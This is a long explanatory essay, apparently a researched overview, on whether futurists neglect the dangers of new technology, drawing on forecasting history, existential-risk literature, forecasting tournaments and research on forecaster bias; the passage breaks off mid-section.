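# Do futurists neglect the dangers of new technology, and is it worth thinking about distant futures?

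## What is the dispute about?

Futurism is the practice of making claims about technology and society decades from now. Writers have long done this as entertainment, and since the Second World War governments, firms and research institutes have paid people to do it systematically. A futurist is anyone, paid or unpaid, who makes or studies such claims, including a strategist in an oil company and a philosopher who writes about human extinction.

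Critics have accused futurists of dwelling on the benefits of new technology and neglecting its dangers. Some people reply that this neglect does little harm because nobody can foresee the distant future well enough to prepare for it. Others hold that thinking about risks early is worthwhile. Participants often conflate these positions, although evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

The dispute is mostly about transformative technologies, which could change society as much as industrialisation did, and their downside risk, the chance and size of the harm they may do. Downside risk is different from disappointment. In 1964, experts in a study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984. Nobody built one, but its absence did no harm. A critic who calls such a forecast hype has shown that the forecaster overrated a benefit,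 but not whether the forecaster also overlooked a danger. The most extreme downside risk is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

### Three claims

The neglect claim is about what futurists write and study, but versions of it differ a good deal in whom they accuse. Maynard's *Thinking innovatively about the risks of technology innovation* (2016) found little but "overflowing optimism" in reports from a consumer electronics show, which is a complaint about journalists and exhibitors more than about futurists. *Techno-Optimists Ignore the Future at Their Peril*, by the professional futurist Uldrich, faulted two of his colleagues, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, for passing over serious problems. The broadest version also comes from inside the field. *Scenarios and foresight*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific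 advances, described a "current tendency of foresight work to identify positive or preferred futures" and asked for more attention to unlikely and undesirable ones, including existential risks.

GESDA's wording points to an innocent explanation. A foresight programme is an organised study of future technology, which a government or firm usually runs to guide research and investment. People who want to know where to invest will ask which future they prefer. Studying a technology's likely effects for policymakers, including harmful ones, is called technology assessment, and often happens in another office. Someone who read only foresight programmes would therefore find more hope than there is in the literature as a whole. But the division isn't clean. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) says that decision-makers look ahead both to prepare for events and to exploit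 opportunities, so a programme that looked only for opportunities would be doing half its job.

"Neglect" also needs a standard, since some dangers deserve little attention. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson said that effort spent on a future scenario should be roughly proportional to its probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. By that rule, a scenario with a 2% chance would get about 2% of the effort, or more if it would be a catastrophe. Hanson acknowledged that people don't know how extreme a scenario is until they have explored it, so he would add only a little effort for extreme consequences at the start. A serious danger may therefore go unexamined because it looks mild at first.

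The strong form of the futility claim is that nobody can know anything useful about technology several decades off, so all effort to prepare for it is wasted. The weaker and more common form is that most such effort is wasted, because the future that arrives is rarely the one people prepared for. Some critics also object to speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate about technologies that do not exist and may never exist, because they think it draws attention away from harms already under way.

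Helmer (1977), one of the founders of organised forecasting, gave an early answer to the strong form of the futility claim. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, he admitted that forecasts reaching more than a few years ahead had often been wrong, and that forecasters had missed developments as large as the 1973 oil embargo. But he argued that planners who refuse forecasts still rely on them. Someone who grows trees for profit must decide now whether to grow them for lumber or for woodpulp, and that decision rests on some expectation, even if unstated, about demand for wooden houses and newsprint decades later. Helmer wanted people to judge forecasting by how well it separates uncertainty that more work could remove from uncertainty that nobody can remove. His argument succeeds against the view that one can decline to think about the future. It is less effective against the weaker form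 of the futility claim, because an organised study might still not improve on a planner's guess by enough to repay its cost. Helmer replied that even a slight improvement may be worth having, and that experts' long-range forecasts can be quite accurate. He cited a survey at the Institute for the Future, a research group he had helped to found. Of the events to which experts had earlier given, for example, a 60% chance of happening by the time of the survey, about 60% had happened. His source for the survey is a paper from 1970, only six years after the RAND study, so the survey bears more on forecasts a few years ahead than on forecasts decades ahead.

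The early-thought claim concerns a narrower activity, thinking about risks before they are pressing. Its defenders think this may help people identify a danger while it is still easy to avoid and work out which warning signs to watch for. It may also allow field-building, which means training people and founding institutions before the problem becomes pressing. Hanson is among the doubters, since he expects that people who wait will know more and have more money to spend.

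### How the claims bear on each other

Neglecting the dangers of new technology does little harm if preparation is useless, but if early thought helps, the harm from neglect grows with the size of the danger. So evidence that futurists neglect dangers is not enough to show that they should write more about them. Even if futurists write ten pages on benefits for every page on dangers, more pages on dangers would be worth writing only if early thought helps.

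Some people excuse futurists for neglecting dangers by arguing that nobody can foresee a technology's effects forty years ahead. They seldom mention that this would make hopeful forecasts as useless as warnings, so futurists should make fewer of both. Keeping the hopeful forecasts and dropping the warnings makes sense only if benefits are easier to foresee than harms. There is a better argument for giving harms more attention than benefits. Firms pursue benefits they can sell, whether or not a futurist has described them, while few people earn anything by preventing a harm that is decades away.

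The weaker forms of the futility claim and the early-thought claim can both be true. In an invented example, a government pays for twenty early studies of possible dangers at one million dollars each. Nineteen come to nothing, and one allows it to avoid a loss of fifty million. A sceptic who said that most such work is waste would be right, but the government would still be thirty million dollars ahead. The two sides then disagree about how large and how frequent the successes are, and whether anyone can pick likely ones in advance. Neither a list of failures nor a single famous success settles that.

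Even if thinking early about dangers is useful in general, one more person may add little when plenty of people are already working on a particular danger. Early thought might also do harm. Hanson worries that people who hear repeated alarms about a distant problem will stop listening before the problem arrives. If he is right, some neglect of a danger in its early decades would be good, a possibility that most people who accuse futurists of neglect do not consider.

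### Predicting a technology, predicting its effects, and preparing

People in this dispute also mix up three activities that call for different kinds of evidence: predicting that a technology will exist, predicting what it will do to people, and preparing for effects that may never come.

Predicting when a technology will arrive is different from predicting how it will be used. For RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts when various inventions would arrive over the following fifty years. The experts expected simple, inexpensive fertility control, by pill or otherwise, at about 1970. Gordon and Helmer then added their own thoughts on what this might mean for war. A country might covertly dose an enemy's water supply to shrink its population. Contraceptive aid to poor countries, on the other hand, might remove a cause of war by relieving population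 pressure. Getting the date right would not have told anyone which of these uses to expect.

Even an expected event can have surprising effects. *The Foresight Saga* (openDemocracy, 2005), a notice of a lecture by the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, drew this lesson from Hurricane Katrina. Americans understood the physical effects of a hurricane of the highest category better than its social effects, and the storm led them to rediscover poverty in their own country.

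Many forecasts of effects are also conditional, because they depend on how people respond. The 1964 experts put the chance of getting to 1984 without a third world war at 80 to 85% if trends continued, and at 95% if governments adopted suitable policies. Policymakers most need conditional forecasts, as Helmer later stressed, but these forecasts are hard to score. If governments had adopted the policies and no war had come, an observer could not have told whether the warning was sound or the danger imaginary. Gordon and Helmer knew the objection that a forecast can defeat itself by prompting people to act on it.

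Preparing for an event requires less knowledge than predicting it. In the late 1960s, planners at Royal Dutch Shell began writing scenarios, plausible stories of several different futures, and took the company's executives through them. Rejeski and Olson (2006), in *Has Futurism Failed?*, a history in the Wilson Quarterly, credit the exercise with leading Shell to diversify its sources of oil before the embargo of 1973–74. The planners did not have to predict whether or when an embargo would come, only to persuade executives that a break in supply was possible and that a hedge was worth its price. This is a single success, reported by two sympathetic writers, and it concerns an oil supply rather than a new technology. But it shows that a person can doubt long-range prediction and still favour preparation. Preparation, like insurance, should be judged by whether its price was reasonable given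 the chance of the loss, not by whether the loss occurred.

### A short history of organised futurism

People worried about where technology leads before futurism was a profession. A reply to technology enthusiasts, published by the Association of Professional Futurists, traces warnings about "science-led progress" over two centuries, including those of Thoreau, H. G. Wells and dystopian science fiction. Organised study of the future began after 1945, largely at RAND, which the United States Air Force had set up to think about future weapons. Herman Kahn developed scenarios there to confront military planners with the possible outcomes of a nuclear war. He later turned to civilian forecasting, most famously in a book about the year 2000, written with Anthony Wiener.

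RAND also produced the Delphi survey, in which experts forecast, see the group's answers and revise over several rounds. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to experiments in the early 1950s, but Gordon and Helmer applied it to the distant future in their 1964 study. They approached about 150 people, 82 of whom answered, and gave each of six panels four questionnaires, about two months apart. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), by the same Helmer, sets out the standard procedure, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group to defend it or reconsider. In the 1964 study, the spread of answers to repeated questions typically shrank to about five-eighths of its initial width, which shows greater agreement but not necessarily greater accuracy.

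These early futurists did consider danger. Two of the six panels dealt with war and weapons, and Gordon and Helmer gave averting "possible calamities" as one reason for forecasting. Near the end they drew four warnings from the panels' answers, about war by escalation or accident, unequal distribution of resources, mass unemployment through automation, and the misuse of genetic control over human beings. A critic could fairly call this treatment thin, since the warnings fill about two pages in a report of more than sixty, most of it dates and methods.

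In the 1970s environmental warnings reached a mass public. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, forecast a probable collapse of population and industry within a century if existing trends continued, and *The Global 2000 Report*, which President Carter had requested, sold 1.5 million copies. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment but closed it in 1995. According to Rejeski and Olson, Congress suspected the staff of having a liberal bias and practising "technology arrestment". They also say that economists, business leaders and politicians had welcomed Kahn's scenarios of rapid growth, and that most of them rejected the gloomy ones. Futurists may therefore seem to neglect dangers partly because their audience favoured optimistic scenarios. Organised foresight continued after the Cold War, when dozens of countries, among them Norway, Germany and Britain, launched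 national exercises, according to the Wilson Quarterly history.

Technology enthusiasts were more prominent in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the notes for its podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, the Foresight Institute began in 1987 "on a vision of guiding powerful technologies". Around the same time, transhumanists argued that humanity should use new technology to overcome its biological limits.

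The study of existential risk grew out of that milieu after 2000, and a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom is one of its founding texts. *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) divides the field into three waves and describes the first as explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian". The people who most wanted the technologies were therefore among the first to study systematically how those technologies might end human history, so it is too simple to describe enthusiasts as blind to danger. The field also had predecessors. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) follows people who tried to avert nuclear, environmental and technological threats over seventy-five years.

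By the 2020s some observers saw the opposite imbalance. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the assumptions behind forecasts of catastrophe from AI, note that such fears were once confined to science fiction and now shape debate. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, lamented that so many people who take the long-term future seriously have made one scenario of sudden AI disaster their default. His complaint and GESDA's can both be accurate because they describe different people. Cooke, in *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, observes that the forecasting and prediction-market communities overlook much of the useful work in futures studies and disaster research. A survey of any one of these groups would therefore be weak evidence about futurists in general.

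## Do futurists say more about benefits than dangers?

Counting pages on benefits and pages on dangers would not show whether futurists neglect the dangers. Hanson's rule is that attention should be proportional to probability, with some extra for extreme consequences, so ten pages on benefits for every page on dangers may be fair if benefits are much more likely. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of making travel a little cheaper and a 1% chance of killing a million people. In strict proportion, the danger would get one page for every ninety on the benefit. Almost anyone would give it more because of the deaths, but Hanson did not say how much more. People who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about whether futurists neglect the danger.

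The rule also doesn't account for whether anyone can do anything about the danger. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) treated a risk as more serious if its probability is substantial and human action can change that probability. He was content to leave the risk of conquest by extraterrestrials to later generations. Nobody can do anything about that risk now, so ignoring it is not neglect in any meaningful sense.

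Futurists divide the work among themselves, so it helps to look at each group separately and check whether anyone else studies what that group leaves out.

### Foresight programmes and technology assessment

Government foresight programmes look for benefits by definition. Martin (1996), in *Technology foresight*, drew on the experience of six countries and described foresight as a process in which scientists, industrialists, officials and others work together to identify the research and emerging technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits".

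Britain's first programme, in the mid-1990s, fits this definition well. *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight* (Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling, 2009) describes how panels of industrialists, officials and academics identified the main trends in an economic sector over the next ten to twenty years. The panels wrote scenarios, consulted more widely through workshops and Delphi surveys, and recommended research into technologies that were both feasible and likely to bring social and economic benefits. This procedure had no obvious place for a feasible but dangerous technology, unless someone proposed research to make it safer.

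Governments concentrated on benefits because they believed that firms look only a short way ahead and so do too little research, and they wanted to push firms into taking a longer view. This weakens the argument that dangers deserve more attention because firms will pursue the benefits anyway. Firms pursue benefits they can sell soon, but officials who set up foresight programmes thought that distant benefits needed promoting too.

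Technology assessors instead try to reduce the "human and social costs" of learning by trial and error, according to Van Zwanenberg and colleagues' definition. The practice began in the United States in the 1960s, partly in response to the environmental and anti-nuclear movements, and gained an official body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Supporters hoped that experts would forecast the full range of a technology's consequences and leave politicians to choose among policies. Other industrialised countries set up similar bodies in the 1970s and 1980s, usually with less money.

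Congress closed the American office for studying technology's harmful effects in 1995, at about the time that Britain began its first national search for beneficial technologies. Technology assessment then declined in the United States but continued elsewhere, especially in Europe. Danish assessors involved trade unions, journalists and members of the public, and Dutch assessors tried to influence designs while engineers were still working on them. The complaint that official futurism neglects danger is therefore better founded in the United States than in Denmark.

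Foresight and technology assessment also differ in influence. Foresight programmes have worked closely with the firms and researchers who develop technology, although they have not always had a direct link to funding. Technology assessors mostly advise parliaments, so they have no direct influence over the people who choose technologies. A government could therefore publish as much about dangers as about benefits and still act mainly on the benefits.

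Some official research on harm has also become narrow. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues point out that risk analysts usually examine one plant or product, and usually only its direct physical effects. An analyst who checks whether a pesticide poisons farm workers will not ask what a whole new way of farming would do to villages. Where the foresight programme covers economic gains and the risk analyst covers poisoning, the wider social harms may go unstudied.

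There is good evidence that government programmes emphasise benefits more than dangers, and they do so deliberately. This evidence is about what officials asked for, and only indirectly about what the programmes produced. "Social benefits" can include protection from harm, so a panel that recommended vaccine research because it feared an epidemic would have been thinking about danger while following its instructions.

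### Scenarios of growth and collapse

Published scenarios offer a more direct test, because readers can classify the future each one describes. The futurist Jim Dator proposed four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline (a society that accepts strict limits) and transformation (a fundamental change in human life). In *fun with scenario archetypes*, a futurist who uses Dator's scheme describes continued growth as the "official" view of all modern governments, educational systems and organisations. If that is right, organisations may still plan for growth even if they have read plenty about collapse. But this is a practitioner's judgement and isn't based on a count.

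Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, devised a method that uses software to search documents about the future for material that fits each of Dator's four types. They tried it on documents about the future of work. Such software could in principle measure how much of a literature describes growth and how much describes collapse, but Fergnani and Jackson wanted raw material for writing one scenario of each type. A team that follows their method will therefore end up with one story of growth and one of collapse, whatever the proportions in the original documents.

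*Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012) collected more than 450 scenarios that appeared between 1997 and 2011. It sorted more than 160 of them into three kinds of world proposed in 1997 by the Global Scenario Group, a research network, including business as usual and a slide into barbarism. That barbarism is a standard category counts against the idea that scenario writers ignore bad outcomes. It is weaker evidence that they consider the dangers of technology, since a society can break down without any new invention.

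Even a full tally of hopeful and gloomy scenarios would be hard to interpret. Writers whose template requires a disaster scenario will include one whether or not they take disaster seriously. A planning team may write one cheerful scenario, one gloomy one and one in between, and spend its whole budget on the one in between. The tally would show equal attention to good and bad outcomes, although the team had prepared for neither.

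### The transhumanists' turn to danger

Transhumanists changed their emphasis within about a decade. The Extropians, the best-known transhumanist group of the 1980s and 1990s, gathered around the philosopher Max More. They wanted technology to develop faster and distrusted government. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that by the late 1990s this optimism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted academics and policymakers to take them seriously. Bostrom and others set up new organisations with a more sober tone, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

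Bostrom's 2002 paper is the clearest sign of the change. He listed eleven ways in which intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, because someone might release microscopic machines that copy themselves and consume the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, and a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, came fourth. Natural pandemics, asteroids and runaway global warming came last. Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.

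Bostrom still saw value in the technologies, however. He defined existential risk to include a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so failing to develop advanced technology also counted as a disaster. He also argued for getting superintelligence early, since it could help people deal with other risks and they would have to face its dangers eventually. A researcher who counted the warnings in his paper would therefore include some about having too little technology, which a critic of techno-optimism would count as claims about technology's benefits.

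Gleiberman is hostile to the whole change. She calls it "inoculation", meaning that promoters of an idea admit its flaws in advance to protect it from attack. In her account, transhumanists began to talk about safety while still pursuing superintelligence, human enhancement and the colonisation of space. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes argued that the movement would win more public and political support if it worked to make new technologies safe and accepted a role for government.

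Hughes's document shows that at least one prominent transhumanist saw a tactical advantage in talking about safety. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom, who presented an early version of his paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, before Hughes wrote. His audience was already interested in powerful technologies and needed no reassurance. Bostrom may still have had a tactical motive, because Gleiberman dates the wish for respectability to the late 1990s. But the question here is what futurists wrote about, and Gleiberman agrees with the people she criticises that transhumanists quickly took up the emphasis on safety.

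Her reading does raise the possibility of a narrower neglect, in which writers who want a technology discuss at length how to build it safely but say little about whether to build it. Bostrom fits this description only in part. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he was even willing to consider force against a country that refused to control advanced nanotechnology. But he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, so he gave more thought to the order in which technologies arrive than to doing without them.

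### How many papers are there on extinction?

Bostrom also accused other scholars of neglect, writing in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. Among other explanations, he suggested that people had only recently begun to understand the technologies behind many of the gravest risks, and that people dislike thinking about depressing subjects.

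Bostrom later supplied numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found about 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, his critics repeated the comparison in 2020 with more search terms and a second database, JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences.

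| Search term | Scopus, reported 2013 | Scopus, 2020 | JSTOR, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 900 | 2,103 | not given |
| Human extinction | fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| Existential risk | not given | just over 100 | just over 100 |
| Genocide | not given | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | not given | 138,280 | 134,089 |

The critics' Scopus search supports Bostrom. Papers on human extinction had at least doubled, but so had papers on dung beetles, which still outnumbered them by about twenty to one. The JSTOR figure for human extinction is suspect. It is higher than the figure for genocide, a subject with its own journals and university departments, which suggests that the search picked up all texts containing both "human" and "extinction", including many about the extinction of animals. The critics warn that their Scopus figure for "extinction" is too high, because psychologists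 use the word for the fading of a learned response.

Their stronger point is that Bostrom chose narrow terms. Scholars have written a great deal about nuclear war, pandemics and engineered biological weapons without calling them existential risks, so his count leaves out much of the research on these dangers. But most work on pandemics concerns outbreaks that could not have ended the human species, and it may be of little help in understanding how one could. Researchers have not neglected the dangers of nuclear and biological technology in general, but as of 2020 they had written little about the most extreme outcomes, at least under terms like "existential risk".

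The critics also object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes genocide, which he classifies as a local disaster because humanity as a whole survives it. They argue that genocide should count because people who commit it try to remake humanity permanently. The literature on genocide is mostly about past atrocities and how to prevent more of them, so under either definition it does little to show whether futurists attend to the dangers of new technology.

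Dung beetles are also an odd comparison. They make the neglect of extinction look absurd, but they don't show whether scholars favour benefits over dangers. Showing that would require comparing, for example, the number of papers on the medical promise of genetic engineering with the number on its use in weapons. Neither Bostrom's figures nor his critics' include such a comparison.

### What specialists and forecasters expect

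If attention should follow probability, it matters how likely the dangers are, and informed people disagree about that. The largest attempt to measure their disagreement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range probability forecasts. They estimated the probability of catastrophe, extinction and dozens of nearer events. They explained their reasoning, argued with one another and could revise their estimates. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

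According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist in a forecasting tournament put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither group moved materially towards the other during four months of discussion.

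Hanson's rule implies that someone who accepts the specialists' estimate of extinction risk should want about six times as much attention given to it as someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate. Two people could therefore agree about everything in the same books but disagree about whether the authors neglect danger.

There are reasons to treat the figures with caution. The organisers accepted that their specialists did not represent specialists at large. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often worry about extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

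The wording of a question can also change estimates greatly. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, estimated a risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most specialists had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could close or widen the gap between 6% and 1%.

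By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no difference in accuracy on those questions between superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

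Superforecasters and specialists were both too hopeful about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and specialists 600,000.

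Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI systems, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and specialists 24.6%. One result was a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Someone who looks forward to capable AI will think the forecasters were too pessimistic, while someone who fears it will think they were complacent.

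Specialists expected more change than superforecasters did in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to expect it to have large effects, both good and bad, which would also help explain the specialists' higher estimates of catastrophe. Two fields are too few to establish this, especially since different specialists answered in each. But if it is right, the specialists can't simply be divided into optimists and pessimists.

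The organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The groups' records on those questions therefore don't show whether 6% or 1% is the better estimate of the risk of extinction.

The tournament is also a limited test of the neglect claim, because the organisers chose the dangers and asked about them. The answers therefore do not show how much the participants would have written about benefits unprompted. However, the specialists in this sample gave higher estimates of danger than the generalists, which counts against one version of the claim, that people who know a technology best are the most inclined to play down its dangers.

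### Does AI get too much attention?

Hanson made the opposite complaint in a 2019 interview. According to AI Impacts' summary, he thought that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future focused on AI risk. He wanted more futurists to explore other scenarios, and he doubted that AI would destroy much more of the future's value than the others would. By his own rule, then, extreme consequences were not a strong reason to give AI extra attention.

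Hanson's complaint depended heavily on his view that human-level AI would take at least a century and perhaps several. AI researchers often forecast about fifty years, but he distrusted these forecasts because the researchers' answers were inconsistent. In one survey, they put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far off as the date when computers would be able to do almost everything. Bergal, one of his two interviewers in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019), thought that these long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI.

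Evidence since then has weakened Hanson's position. AI systems passed the tournament's tests sooner than either specialists or superforecasters had expected, and anyone who now thinks early arrival is more likely should also want more attention to the risk in the near future. This makes the strongest reason for calling the 2019 share of attention far too large less convincing, though it does not prove that the share was right.

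People who accept the rapid progress can still disagree widely about the danger. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Under Hanson's rule, before any extra weight for extreme consequences, the first group would give AI risk a fifth of its attention and the second about a thousandth. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether futurists write enough about AI risk, however that writing was measured.

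Hanson's complaint is about how long-term thinkers divide their attention, while people who say that the dangers of AI are neglected usually have in mind something closer to the attention of everyone whose work concerns AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 people study the long-term future full time, that 120 of them work on AI risk, and that 50,000 people work on building AI. AI risk then takes up 60% of the attention of long-term thinkers, which may well be too much, but less than a quarter of one per cent of the attention of everyone whose work concerns AI, which may well be too little.

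Hanson's complaint can also be a charge that futurists neglect some dangers. If most of the few people who study distant dangers choose the same one, fewer are left to study the others. In the invented example, the other 80 people would have to cover engineered diseases, nuclear war, nanotechnology and any dangers nobody has thought of yet.

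## What could bias forecasters towards hope or alarm?

Forecasters are biased if they tend to expect more good or more harm than the evidence supports. Writing mostly about benefits doesn't necessarily show bias, since members of a foresight panel may be doing what officials asked.

Forecasters who expect too much of a technology can overrate its harm too. For example, someone who is too confident that amateurs will soon be able to engineer viruses therefore overrates the danger of an attack. Much of the research on forecasters is about whether they expect too much of new technology, which is a different question from whether they underrate its harm, as the neglect claim says.

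### Who does the work, and who pays for it

The simplest explanation for excessive hope is that people who find a technology exciting are more likely to make a career of writing about it. But many researchers on existential risk study the future because it frightens them. If choice of career biases forecasters at all, it probably makes those who write about their favourite technology too hopeful and those who study extinction too fearful.

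The organisers of a study can also bias it towards hope through their choice of experts. In slides on how to manipulate a Delphi survey, Steinmüller, a consultant at the German foresight firm Z_punkt, lists tricks such as inviting only experts whose opinions the organisers already know, and offering rewards that attract some experts more than others. He also suggests using a Delphi to block an unwanted change, presumably by consulting experts who would lose from it. The slides show that practitioners know these tricks, but not how often they use them.

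Clients may pay for good news too, as the welcome for Kahn's scenarios of growth suggests. The closest thing to a test comes from transport planning, where forecasts of a railway's cost and passenger numbers can be checked within a few years. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes such forecasts as highly inaccurate and biased, and reports that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl tested several explanations. Planners might have poor data and methods, sincerely expect too much, or shade the figures to get the project approved. Flyvbjerg doubted that poor data and methods were to blame, because errors of that sort should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve, and they had done neither over several decades.

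This evidence comes from working forecasters whose errors later became clear. However, a railway planner may lose the project if the forecast is gloomy, while a futurist writing about 2060 usually has less at stake. Some clients want to hear about dangers. For example, foundations that fear human extinction pay people to study it. Payment probably biases forecasters towards what the client already believes, which is often, but not always, good news.

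### Do experts expect what they want?

Desirability bias is people's tendency to think an event is more likely because they want it to happen. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, looked for it in six Delphi surveys. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to developments they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to those they did not want. The difference shrank as participants saw the group's answers and revised their own, but it did not always disappear.

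This is some of the best evidence for a bias towards hope, because the participants took part in foresight studies and the bias affected bad outcomes as well as good ones. But a link between wanting and expecting does not prove that anyone was wrong. People work to bring about what they want, so desirable developments may really be more likely. Experts who think a change is inevitable may also talk themselves into liking it. Proving an error would require waiting to see whether desirable developments happened less often than the experts said, and undesirable ones more often.

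Ecken and colleagues worry most about panels whose members all want the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten experts would each give a new kind of battery a 40% chance if they had no stake in it, but say 55% because they all want it. In a Delphi survey, each expert then sees that the others agree and has no reason to revise. If five wanted the battery and five dreaded it, their answers would differ, and the disagreement would make some of them reconsider. The method is therefore better at correcting for one person's wishes than for those of a whole profession. Ecken and colleagues propose a calculation organisers can do afterwards to estimate how far the panel's wishes affected its answers.

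Organisers can introduce other distortions through the questions they ask. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists framing (the effect of a question's wording) and anchoring (the influence of a number that participants have already seen). Either can push forecasts towards hope or alarm, depending on the wording or number used.

Expertise may itself make forecasters more optimistic. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied a German technology Delphi of 1993 and an Austrian one of 1998, in which participants rated their own expertise. The more expert they considered themselves, the more optimistic they were. Among the top experts, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was and who could lead in exploiting it. Tichy blamed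 the experts' personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to adopt it.

The gap between business and the universities suggests that experts' interests matter as well as their knowledge. But Tichy wrote nine years after the German survey and four years after the Austrian one, which was probably too soon to check most of the long-range answers against events. "Over-optimistic" may therefore mean little more than "more optimistic than less specialised participants", who could have been wrong themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later tournament, specialists were too hopeful about climate technology but too cautious about AI. We can also infer little about harm from Tichy's result, because people can overrate a product's commercial prospects without thinking it safe.

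### Do distant plans look better than near ones?

Psychologists have suggested that an action looks better when it is further in the future. In *The pros and cons of temporally near and distant action*, Liberman, Eyal and colleagues (2004) found that people consider the arguments against an action only if the arguments for it are good enough, but consider the arguments for it regardless. Someone invited to a concert, for example, first asks whether she would enjoy the music, and wonders who will look after the children only if she would. The psychologists concluded that arguments in favour belong to the general idea of an action, and arguments against belong more to its details. They thought people picture distant events in general terms, so they expected arguments in favour to dominate when the action is a long way off.

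In five further studies, participants listed arguments for and against new exam procedures, public policies and personal behaviour. As predicted, they came up with more arguments for an action and fewer against it when it was due to happen later. A futurist with the same habit would list many advantages of a technology due in 2050 and few drawbacks.

Applying results about exam procedures to technology is a large extrapolation, however. The experiments were about actions, and banning a technology is also an action. By the same reasoning, a person asked about a ban that would begin in 2050 should think of more arguments for it than against it. So even if distance makes proposals look better, it may favour proposals to restrict a technology as much as proposals to build it.

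Construal level theory, which underlies the prediction, has also done badly in a large test. The theory holds that people think more abstractly about whatever is distant from them in time, space or some other respect. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants, 2,941 of whom took part in the experiment on distance in time. They measured abstraction with a questionnaire that offers a concrete and an abstract description of the same everyday act. For example, locking a door might be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house.

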